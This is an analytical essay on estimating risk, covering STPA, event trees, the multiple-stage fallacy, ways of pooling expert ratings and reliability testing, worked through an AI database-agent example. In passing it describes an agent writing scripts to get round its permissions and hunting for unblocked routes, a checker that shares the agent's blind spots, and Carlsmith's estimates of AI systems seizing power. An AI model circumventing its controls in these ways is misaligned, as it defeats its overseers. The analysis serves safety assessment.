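In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that two properties make some accidents unavoidable. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In a system with both properties, several small faults, each harmless alone, can combine into an accident nobody imagined. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

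Leveson went further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that an accident can happen even if every component does what its designers required. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its software shut down the engines too early. Engineers knew that the sensors on the landing legs might produce a brief signal when the legs unfolded. They did, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

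The database could be lost in a similar way. The company asks the agent to free some disk space by deleting tables that nobody has opened for 90 days. One of the tables the agent tries to delete holds tax records that the finance department opens once a year. The checker looks at the same usage log as the agent, sees no recent activity and correctly passes the command. The backup works too, but the company keeps copies for only 30 days, and the accountants don't look for the table until the spring.

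The first step on the dangerous path in the panel's event tree is that the agent misreads its instruction. That did not happen in this history, so the panel would count it as a success, and more accurate ratings of the four steps wouldn't change that.

Leveson concludes that a chain of events is the wrong model for such accidents. She describes safety as a problem of control, in which people and devices have to keep a process within safe limits, and asks how each of them could treat a dangerous command as safe and give it.

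### STPA on the database

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Here the loss is the destruction of records the company needs, and the dangerous condition is that a delete command can reach the last copy of such a record. The analysts then reverse this condition to get a rule for the whole system, which is that nothing may delete the last copy of a record that is still needed.

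Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process and what information comes back. Managers set the agent's permissions and read a monthly report. The agent sends commands to the database and reads the usage log. The checker can block those commands. Staff can restore lost tables from the backup.

The analysts then take each command in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the agent's delete command, the answers might be these:

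| How the command could be unsafe | In the database |
|---|---|
| Given when it causes danger | The agent deletes a table that finance still needs |
| Not given when it is needed | Old test data fills the disk, and the database can't save new records |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a table before the nightly backup has copied it |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A clean-up runs on from the test tables into the live ones |

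Finally, they look for reasons why a controller would act this way. The agent might delete the tax table because the log shows when someone last opened it but not when someone will next need it. The checker can't correct the mistake because it relies on the same log. The backup expires too soon because whoever chose 30 days assumed staff would notice a loss quickly. Each reason suggests a repair, such as requiring the table's owner to approve a deletion or keeping backups for at least 13 months.

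The analysts arrive at the tax table by asking what information the agent has and lacks, without having to imagine the whole accident in advance.

But STPA produces no probability, so it can't by itself support a claim that the yearly risk is at most 1%. Leveson doesn't regard this as a loss, because she sees little basis for putting numbers on software errors and human decisions. The analysts can also leave something out of the diagram. If they forget the finance department, they may never ask when it needs its records.

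Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the methods that AI developers could adapt. An AI agent makes the diagram harder to draw because it may find commands that nobody gave it, for instance by writing a script that empties a table without using the delete command. The last stage is also harder, because engineers can look up what a conventional program assumes about its surroundings but can only infer what an AI model has concluded from a usage log.

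### The defence of sequences

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment can reply that a sequence can include steps in which nothing breaks. The panel could write the tax-table accident as a sequence: the company owns a table that people open once a year, the agent judges tables by when someone last opened them, and the backup expires before anyone looks. Experts can rate each step given the ones before it and add the result to the total like any other.

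This is a good reply to the claim that sequences can't represent interactions, but people who think in sequences may still not find the interactions. In their *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found everything the older methods found, as well as further scenarios involving software and no component failure. As developers of STPA, they are not its ideal judges, and the number of extra scenarios doesn't show how much risk they carry. A company that can afford both methods could use STPA to find scenarios and then ask its panel to rate them.

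The defenders also point out that lists improve with experience. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. The aircraft failed in several early flights. Once engineers know of such a link, they can add it to every later analysis, but the accident has to happen first. That may be tolerable when one company loses a table, but a developer can't wait for several catastrophes to learn what to list.

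### Systems with no fixed job

Experience helps most when the system and its job stay the same. Jackson and colleagues say that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but that developers of general-purpose AI can't, because their systems have broad abilities and work in open-ended environments.

The number of combinations alone makes it hard to list every way an agent can fail. An agent with 20 tools can use them in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. An email tool and a payment tool may each be safe on their own, but an agent with both could be led by a stranger's message to pay a false invoice. Every new tool, task or customer adds more combinations, and a reviewer can examine only a few of them. A company has a much better chance of producing a usable list if it restricts its agent to one database and a small set of commands.

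A list of failures can also become incomplete when the AI model is replaced. A pump of the same design will mostly fail in the same ways next year, but a new version of a model may do things its predecessor couldn't. Suppose the panel crossed out "agent writes its own script to get around the permissions" because the old model couldn't write one that worked. That sequence has to go back on the list when the company installs a better model, but by then everyone may have forgotten it. Past incidents also become a less reliable guide, because they happened to a different system.

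Omissions are even more dangerous when a system works against its owners. Overlooking an accidental fault doesn't make it more likely. But a hacker, or an agent trying to get around its controls, will look for routes that nobody has blocked, which are often the ones the panel didn't list. A sequence of events that would very rarely happen by accident could then become the most likely way for the system to fail.

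Published work on AI lists only some of the ways a system could fail. Touzet and colleagues found that the available scenarios tend to concentrate on one area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually leave out part of the path from the source of danger to the harm. For example, the risks from the nine scenarios in SaferAI's cyber study would not add up to the total risk, because the team favored attacks that were already common.

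### Partial remedies

A developer can estimate how many failures have been missed by asking two teams to write lists separately and then comparing them. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch are marked. In the hospital study, each team listed 50 failures, and 17 of these were on both lists, so each team had found 34% of the other's failures. If each had also found about 34% of all the possible failures, the total would be about 147. The two lists together contained 83, so about 64 would be on neither.

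That figure is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. People with the same training tend to think of the same failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. When teams describe the same failure in different words, the overlap appears smaller and the estimate is too high. A small overlap is therefore a good reason to distrust a list, but a large one is weak evidence that the list is complete. For example, both hospital teams overlooked missed doses, and comparing their lists could not have revealed the omission.

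A systematic checklist might help with such shared blind spots. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others in which assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they consider the harm the system could do by being good at something as well as by being bad at it. They also work backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust, but Wisakanto is one of them, so this is not an independent assessment, and a checklist can still omit a category.

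Incident records are an independent check on a list of possible failures, and they would have shown the hospital teams what they had missed. They work well for frequent failures with modest consequences, and including near misses can extend them to some rarer ones. But they can also limit which failures people imagine. Slovic and colleagues quote a study of flood plains in which managers seemed to worry only about losses up to those of the worst recent flood. An AI developer that lists only the kinds of failure it has already seen could make the same mistake.

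The remaining option is to add an allowance for failures missing from the list. Asking the panel to guess the allowance is risky, since the mechanics' guess was about half what it should have been. Incident records are a better starting point. In the hospitals, 13 of the 22 reported incidents were of listed types, so there were about 1.7 times as many incidents as the list covered. If the database company's records showed the same pattern, its 1% estimate would rise to about 1.7% and exceed the limit. Even this assumes that unlisted failures make up the same share of disasters as of everyday mistakes, and their share of disasters may well be larger.

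For some technologies, engineers can base the allowance for unlisted failures on the overall failure rate of similar systems. Slovic and colleagues wrote in 1980 that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir first filled, although engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability. That rate includes every cause of collapse, whether or not anyone had listed it. A new AI model has few similar predecessors, so its developer has little to base an allowance on. If the developer can't rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure from unlisted sequences, it can't justify a claim that the total is one in a million, however small the listed risks are.

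Relying less on the list may be easier than completing it. The database company could keep a permanent copy of its records offline, in a building that the agent can't reach and its password can't open. That copy would protect the records from the misread instruction, the stolen password, the overlooked tax table and many sequences of events that nobody has thought of. The panel would then need a complete list only of the ways the offline copy could be lost or prove unusable, which is a much shorter list.

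## Combining the steps and combining the experts

To turn ratings into a figure for the whole system, the panel multiplies the ratings along each sequence of steps and adds the results. If its members disagree, someone also has to merge their answers. The same ratings can produce totals that differ tenfold, depending on how the panel combines them.

### Multiplying and adding

The product rule for a single sequence holds however strongly the steps depend on one another, as long as every rating is conditional on the earlier steps. If the panel has only general rates, it can conclude only that the chance of all four steps happening lies between zero and the smallest of the four rates. In the database example, the smallest rate is 0.05, which is 500 times the panel's product of 0.0001.

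For several sequences, the panel wants the chance that at least one happens. If the sequences exclude one another, as different paths through an event tree do, the panel adds their probabilities. If two sequences can both happen, the sum counts those cases twice, so it is only an upper limit. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the full range for the chance of "A or B" as at least the larger of the two probabilities and at most their sum. With a 9.5% yearly chance of loss through a misread instruction and 2% through a stolen password, the combined chance is between 9.5% and 11.5%, and it is 11.3% if the two are independent.

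Sequences can also share a step. Suppose a password thief and a dishonest contractor each have a 10% chance of wiping the live tables this year. Either attack does permanent damage only if the backup is unusable, which has a 20% chance. Each sequence then has a 2% chance, and the sum is 4%. Tammet and colleagues count the shared condition once, using the formula c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂/s, where c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities of the two sequences and s is the probability of the part they share, which gives 3.8%.

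The correction for overlap is small and lowers the total, so a panel that adds the probabilities of its listed sequences will never understate their combined risk, even if it knows nothing about how they overlap. But multiplying the probabilities of steps can give a result that is far too low if the panel overlooks a link between two of them.

### Common causes

The panel put the probability that the checker passes a misread command at 0.1. Suppose that figure came from a trial in which testers wrote the destructive commands themselves, and that the checker runs on the same AI model as the agent. An instruction that misleads the agent will then often mislead the checker too, and the probability of passing a misread command may be 0.8. The product becomes 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8 in 10,000 per risky instruction. Over 1,000 independent instructions, the chance of at least one loss is 1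 − (1 − 0.0008)^1,000, which is about 55% instead of 9.5%.

The trial would not have revealed the problem to the panel. The checker may well pass only a tenth of the testers' commands, but the commands that matter are the ones the agent issues after a misreading.

When engineers know the shared condition, they add it to the fault tree as a separate event and calculate the risk with and without it. Suppose 4% of the company's instructions use a table name that has changed its meaning, and both the agent and the checker always get these wrong. On the remaining instructions, each makes mistakes independently about 6% of the time. Each then has an overall error rate of 10%, but they fail together on about 4.4% of instructions, compared with the 1% given by multiplying their error rates.

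Engineers often suspect that shared causes exist but can't name them all. A common shortcut is the beta-factor model, which assumes that some fraction of each part's failures, called beta, comes from causes that disable every part of that kind at once. If two identical pumps each failed to start once in 100 attempts, and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. With a beta of 10%, shared causes alone would disable both about once in 1,000. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the same causes would disable it too.

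For pumps, engineers can estimate beta from failure records at many plants. Nobody has comparable records for agents and checkers built on related AI models, so a panel would have to guess it. The company would probably do better to make the checker as unlike the agent as possible. A model from another developer might be enough, although two models trained on similar text could make some of the same mistakes. A fixed rule that blocks the deletion of any live table would not share any of the agent's misreadings.

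### Scores that can't be multiplied

Many organisations multiply scores instead of probabilities, as the two hospital teams did when they calculated risk priority numbers. The scores only show order, like first, second and third, so multiplying them can rank risks wrongly even if every score is correct.

Suppose the database company scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, with each level ten times the one below. A likelihood of 1 means a 0.001% chance per year, and a severity of 1 means a loss of $1,000.

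| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Product of scores | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer list damaged | 2 (0.01%) | 3 ($100,000) | 6 | $10 |
| All records lost | 1 (0.001%) | 5 ($10 million) | 5 | $100 |

The scores rank the damaged customer list first, although the expected loss from the other risk is ten times greater. Multiplying scores tends to rank middling risks above rare disasters, even though the method is meant to prevent disasters. On this scale, the company could fix the problem by adding the scores, because each extra point means a factor of ten. But that only works if the levels are evenly spaced. If severity 3 means an injury, 4 a death and 5 "reputational damage", neither adding nor multiplying the scores has a clear meaning.

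A risk matrix avoids the arithmetic by giving each combination of likelihood and severity a colour or a rank. It still loses information, because each category covers a range. Say "likely" means a chance of 1% to 10%, "unlikely" means 0.1% to 1%, and "major" means a loss of $1 million to $10 million. A likely, major risk could be a 1% chance of losing $1 million, which is an expected loss of $10,000. An unlikely, major risk could be a 0.9% chance of losing $9 million, which is an expected loss of $81,000. The matrix ranks the first above the second. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such reversals are a particular problem when more frequent risks are less severe, which is common in practice.

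A matrix can still help a company decide which items on a long list to look at first, but it can't support a claim that the yearly risk is at most 1%.

### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to bring real probabilities into broad assessments of AI. Assessors first look for hazards with the checklist of capabilities, knowledge and possible effects described earlier. They trace a path from each hazard to harm in society, gather the available evidence, and place the likelihood and severity of the harm in bands that each cover about an order of magnitude. They also record their assumptions, and a workbook then combines the results into a report card for the whole system.

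According to Murray and colleagues, who reviewed the method, the probability of a harmful scenario is the product of three probabilities: that the AI system has the capability, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. In a hypothetical case, assessors might give a 50% chance that a model can write a certain kind of destructive malware, a 10% chance that someone uses it for that within the year if it can, and a 2% chance that the attack then causes the harm in question, which gives a probability of 1 in 1,000. The assessors combine the matching likelihood band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to find which of ten risk levels applies.

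Each likelihood band has defined odds, so a reader can convert it back into a range of probabilities, which isn't possible with a bare "3 out of 5". Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands because they think giving a precise probability for an unprecedented event would overstate what anyone knows. However, one risk can still be many times greater than another in the same cell.

Three factors are also very few, so the last one has to cover everything between the misuse and the harm, including all the defences. SaferAI's cyber models, in contrast, give each stage of an attack its own probability. The wording also suits misuse better than accidents, such as the database agent misreading an instruction.

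Wisakanto and colleagues break down the path from the AI system to the harm, rather than the system itself. Engineers can break down a power grid by listing its generators, transformers and breakers, looking up how often each one fails, and combining the rates, but a neural network has no such parts with known failure rates. The path to harm has no natural number of steps, so the assessor who chooses the number can influence the answer.

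### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, thinks this influence is so strong that nobody should use the method. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had divided the race into six stages and given Trump at most a 50% chance of getting through each, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky called this a clear instance of a general error.

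By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, according to Arbital's wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy*. Silver's figures gave Trump a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. The article accepts that a low forecast the previous August may have been reasonable. Silver's more likely mistake was to assume that Trump would still have only even odds at each remaining stage after passing the first four. A candidate who has come that far is probably stronger than the forecaster first believed.

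Arbital gives several reasons why such products come out too low. People who imagine that the earlier steps have happened adjust their estimates less than they would if they had seen those steps happen. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, an error that compounds with each step. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90% and a rater splits it into ten necessary steps. The ratings must average about 99% to give the right answer. A rater who is uneasy going above 90% and gives every step 90% ends up with 35%.

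In a non-failure claim, this error favours the developer, because adding a step can never increase the product. The database panel could add "nobody notices the deletion in time" and "no employee has a private copy", each with a probability of 0.5, and the yearly risk would fall from 9.5% to about 2.5%. Both steps may be genuine, but a company whose checker and backup have both failed is probably careless, so the chance that nobody notices could be well above 0.5. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) lists the expert's own interest in a particular value as one of the four standard sources of bias. Employees who want to launch a product have such an interest, and they can lower the estimate by adding steps, without biasing any individual rating.

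Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method. Yudkowsky had cited as a failure of the method Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replies that he did make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, though he agrees that this is hard to do well. He also says he saw no other route to revival likely enough to change the total. He argues that two examples of failure, Silver's and supposedly his own, can't show how often the method fails. He adds that businesses routinely predict how many people will complete a process by multiplying the rates for each stage, and that this works much better than guessing the total.

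The comparison with a business is a fair defence of the multiplication, but it gives little reason to trust a panel's ratings of an unprecedented failure. A business can usually measure how many people get through each stage, and it soon learns whether the total was right, while the panel can do neither.

People also err in the opposite direction, judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error, the conjunction fallacy, in the 1980s. In their best-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would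 break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario required both events.

The two errors arise from different tasks. People tend to overestimate the probability of a vivid story when they judge it as a whole, and to underestimate it when they split the story into many steps and multiply the estimates. Splitting a failure into steps therefore helps correct the first error but makes the second more likely. A panel can guard against both by estimating the probability of the whole sequence directly as well as step by step. If the two answers are far apart, the panel should find out why before it reports either.

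### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contains the most closely examined estimate of this kind in AI safety. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely AI systems were to seize power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand how to gain influence over people and the world.

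He divided the argument for the catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Twelve outside reviewers commented on his report, and nine of them gave one figure for each premise. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records on other forecasting questions, later did the same exercise.

| Premise, given the ones before | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
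|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 25–90% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power wrongly are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–90% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
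| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002–44% | 1% |

The range for the nine reviewers in the last row comes from multiplying each reviewer's ratings together. The lowest product is from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. The other reviewers' ratings differ by at most a factor of nine on any one premise, but these moderate disagreements compound, so their highest product is still about 100 times their lowest.

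Carlsmith anticipated the main objections. He warned that people might treat the premises as less connected than they are, that extra premises might push the total probability down, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He therefore regarded his 5% as a lower bound and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for other routes. But he pointed out that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

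Nate Soares, another of the reviewers, thought that 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put the risk at over 77%. In his view, survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so Carlsmith had split the wrong outcome into steps.

Whether a rater lists conditions for survival or steps towards catastrophe makes a big difference to the estimate. A rater who lists ten conditions for survival and gives each a probability of 0.9 gets a 35% chance of survival and a 65% chance of catastrophe. If the rater instead lists ten steps towards catastrophe with the same probabilities, the chance of catastrophe is 35%. Safety cases can have Soares's version of the problem. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the overall claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it. If a conclusion depends on ten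 independent claims, each held with 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten are true is only 60%.

Some of the estimates seem to fit Yudkowsky's theory. Multiplying the superforecasters' median ratings gives about 0.2%, but their median direct estimate for all six premises was 1%. Daniel Kokotajlo's ratings multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Neither gap is strong evidence. Kokotajlo's overall figure may include catastrophes that don't follow Carlsmith's path, and the product of the superforecasters' median ratings doesn't have to equal the median of their totals. Nobody will know for decades whether 5% was a sensible estimate in 2021, so this case can't show how large the bias is. Readers should look at the individual ratings, because comparing 1% with 5% hides the fact that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much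 less worried about the last three.

### Averaging the experts

A panel that needs one figure can choose among several averages. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the experts' probabilities divided by the number of experts. The median is the middle answer. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers. The form most often used for forecasts, logarithmic pooling, takes the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities.

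These methods differ most when an expert gives a very low probability. If one expert says 0.001 and another says 0.5, the arithmetic mean is about 0.25, while the logarithmic pool is about 0.03, according to *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022). The logarithmic pool is lower because it "takes experts seriously when they assign low probabilities" (*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024). This helps if the expert has good grounds for the low figure, but it also lets one overconfident expert pull down the panel's estimated probability of disaster, and an expert who says zero makes that estimate zero.

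The median has the opposite weakness. Suppose five experts put the chance that the backup fails at 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.5. The arithmetic mean is 0.11. The median is 0.02, and would be the same if the last expert had said 0.99. That makes the median the better summary if the fifth expert misread the question, but if she is the only one who noticed that the backup shares an account with the agent, it discards the panel's most important information.

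No average is correct in every case, and Tammet and colleagues describe when each common rule gives the right answer. A weighted average is correct if the experts describe alternative situations, only one of which is real, and each situation is weighted by its probability. If the experts have separate pieces of evidence about the same event and started from the same prior probability, the panel should combine their odds, and the result can be more extreme than any individual answer. If they are all repeating the same evidence, the geometric mean is right, because repetition should not change the result.

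For example, suppose two experts each say there is a 10% chance that last night's backup is unusable. Both started at 50%, and each then ran a different test that came out well. If the tests are independent, the combined probability is about 1.2%. If both experts had instead read the same test report, it would still be 10%. The experts' ratings are the same in both cases, so whoever combines them has to ask what evidence each rating is based on.

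The result also depends on whether the panel multiplies across steps or averages across experts first. For example, expert A might rate the first of two steps 0.5 and the second 0.01, while expert B rates them 0.01 and 0.5. Each expert's ratings multiply to 0.005, so they agree about the sequence as a whole. If the panel averages the ratings for each step first, it gets 0.255 for both steps and a product of 0.065, which is 13 times the figure both experts would give.

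Suppose A thinks that the agent often misreads instructions but the checker nearly always stops it, while B thinks that the agent rarely misreads them but the checker is poor. If one of them is right about the whole system, the probability of failure is 0.005. But if A knows about agents and B knows about checkers, the panel should use A's rating for the first step and B's for the second, which gives 0.25. If their expertise is reversed, the result is 0.0001. The right order for combining steps and experts therefore depends on whether each expert has a coherent picture of the entire sequence or real knowledge of only one part.

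The nine complete sets of ratings from Carlsmith's reviewers show how much this can matter with real experts.

| Way of averaging | Multiply each reviewer's steps, then average | Average each step, then multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11% | 5.6% |
| Median | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.2% | 1.2% |

All of these figures come from the same 54 ratings. Averaging by step first increased the result for A and B, but here it halves the arithmetic mean. This is because reviewers who rated one premise high tended to rate others high too, and averaging by step removes that pattern. The order makes no difference to the geometric mean of probabilities. That mean depends heavily on Thorstad's ratings, and without them it is 4.7%.

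An analyst who sees the ratings before choosing a method could therefore report anything from about 1% to 11% without changing any of them. Partly for transparency, Bedford and colleagues separate the roles of the expert who supplies the judgements, the analyst who writes the scheme for combining them, and the person who makes the decision. This separation would give more protection if the analyst also had to publish the scheme before the ratings came in. The arithmetic mean of the experts' totals is usually the more cautious choice for an upper limit on a risk, because a few low answers can't pull it down far.

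### Disagreement as information

Earthquake specialists have dealt with this problem for decades. In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed widely for some sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and an electricity industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should be done. In its 1997 guidance, the committee concluded that many of the worst pitfalls were in the procedure, including how studies used their experts, rather than in the seismology.

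SSHAC studies aim to capture the centre, body and range of the views that well-informed specialists would hold after looking at all the evidence, not to get experts to agree on a number. They are therefore supposed to report how far apart the defensible answers are, and a wide spread is a finding about the state of knowledge. Experts who all agreed on a narrow range would have to show that the evidence justified it.

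In the more demanding versions of the process, the participants have distinct roles. Some experts supply data. "Proponents" argue for a particular model of how earthquakes occur or how the ground shakes. "Evaluators" have to weigh all the models impartially, even if they are known for a model of their own, and "integrators" build the final distribution. The participants challenge one another's reasons in a series of workshops. A separate group of reviewers watches from the beginning, while there is still time to correct the procedure.

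The integrators put the remaining disagreements into a logic tree. Each branch is a possible answer to a disputed question, weighted by how credible it is. The analysts then calculate the hazard for each path through the tree and report the spread of results as well as the mean.

The database company could do something similar. Suppose it replaces the checker with a different model from the same developer, and the panel can't agree on whether the new model shares the agent's blind spots. Those who think it does give the checker step 0.8, and the others stay at 0.1. If the integrators put 30% of the weight on the first view and 70% on the second, the average yearly risk is about 23%, but one side thinks the risk is 55% and the other thinks it is 9.5%. Seeing both estimates, and not only the average, would suggest a test to the company. It can find out which side is right by giving the new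 checker the commands that the agent has already misread.

Keeping the branches separate also solves part of the ordering problem, because each view of the system stays intact from the first step to the last. SaferAI's simulation did this more simply, by drawing all the values in a run from the same expert.

SSHAC has limits that matter more for AI than for earthquakes. The weights on the branches are expert judgements, and a tree contains only the models that somebody proposed. The fuller studies are also expensive and can take years. The delay is acceptable for a nuclear plant because the faults beneath it will barely change, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times before the final workshop. A developer could still adopt the cheapest part, publishing each expert's full set of ratings and reasons next to the combined figure.

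## Ratings that rest on a statistical model

Experts often base a rating on a test result. The engineer who watched the checker handle 500 destructive commands could calculate the range of 0.07 to 0.13 with a formula, but still had to judge that the formula applied. If 50 of the commands got through, the standard error of the pass rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or about 0.013, and the range is 0.1 plus or minus two standard errors.

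The range applies if the 500 commands resemble those the checker will handle in use, if a failure on one command doesn't make a failure on the next more likely, and if nobody changes the checker. Otherwise the true rate can lie far outside the range, and more trials of the same kind won't reveal the error.

### What a clean run of tests supports

For critical systems, testers usually want a run of trials without a failure. A system that fails with probability p on each trial passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To support a limit on p with 95% confidence, the run must be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would pass it only 5% of the time. The required length is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

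Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that 95% confidence usually means a system worse than the limit has no more than a 5% chance of passing every test. This is easily mistaken for a 95% probability that the system meets the limit, but the actual probability also depends on how likely the system was to meet the limit before testing.

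Salako and Zhao are mainly concerned with whether trials are independent. They use a model in which a failure on one trial is followed by a failure on the next with probability λ. If the agent's overall failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of about ten. The agent then gets through 30,000 trials without a failure about 74% of the time, compared with 5% if trials were independent, and the testers would need about 300,000 trials for the confidence they thought they had. If λ is 1, every trial has the same outcome as the first, so any number of failure-free trials provides only as much evidence as one.

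Testers of an AI agent can easily create this problem by accident. A team that needs 30,000 instructions will probably write a few hundred and have a program reword them. If the agent treats all versions of an instruction alike, 30,000 trials built from 300 originals count as only 300 and support a limit on the failure rate of 1 in 100.

### Why splitting the failure looks so cheap

The company could instead test each of the four steps separately. Depending on the step, a trial would be clean if the agent read the instruction correctly, the agent had no permission to delete, the checker blocked the command, or the deletion was undone from the backup.

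| Step | Limit to support | Clean trials needed | Instructions needed to reach that many cases in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misreads a risky instruction | 0.1 | 29 | 29 |
| Agent holds permission to delete | 0.05 | 59 | 590 |
| Automatic checker passes the command | 0.1 | 29 | 5,800 |
| Backup fails | 0.2 | 14 | 28,000 |

The four runs total 131 trials. If all four limits hold, the chance of a loss is at most 1 in 10,000 per instruction. Supporting that same limit by testing the whole system would take 30,000 trials.

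Some of the saving comes from lower confidence. Each limit has 95% confidence, but if the tests are independent, the confidence that all four hold is only about 81% (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81). The company can restore 95% confidence for the set by raising the confidence in each limit to 98.7%, which takes only 190 trials instead of 131.

The test conditions are much harder to get right. The 14 restores have to start from the state the agent leaves the database in after it misreads an instruction, uses its permission and gets past the checker. By the panel's ratings, one instruction in 2,000 gets that far. Waiting for 14 such cases would take about 28,000 instructions, almost as many as the testers were trying to avoid. They need only 14 restores because they delete a table themselves instead of waiting.

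So the company avoids running nearly 30,000 trials by assuming that the staged deletions resemble the real ones. That assumption may be reasonable for the backup if the copies sit on a separate machine, since it then matters little how the table was deleted. It is a poor assumption for the checker if the same cause can mislead both the checker and the agent at once.

### The limit on testing software

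Two 1993 papers explain why this matters so much for very low failure rates. Both start from a requirement like those in civil aviation, where a system may have at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

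Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. That observer should put the chance of another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another thousand is therefore one half, and reaching the same odds for a billion hours would take a billion failure-free hours. An observer who already trusts the program needs less testing, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on that prior trust. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the program has even odds of lasting a million, the observer must have more or less believed it at the start.

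Littlewood and Strigini asked what could justify so much trust, and found that each source of evidence gives only limited support. Repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A developer's good record helps only a little. After n successes in n projects, an observer who started from ignorance should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes still leave about an 8% chance of failure. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program, which may not match the program's real surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all this evidence would justify somewhat stronger claims, but not ones several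 orders of magnitude stronger.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

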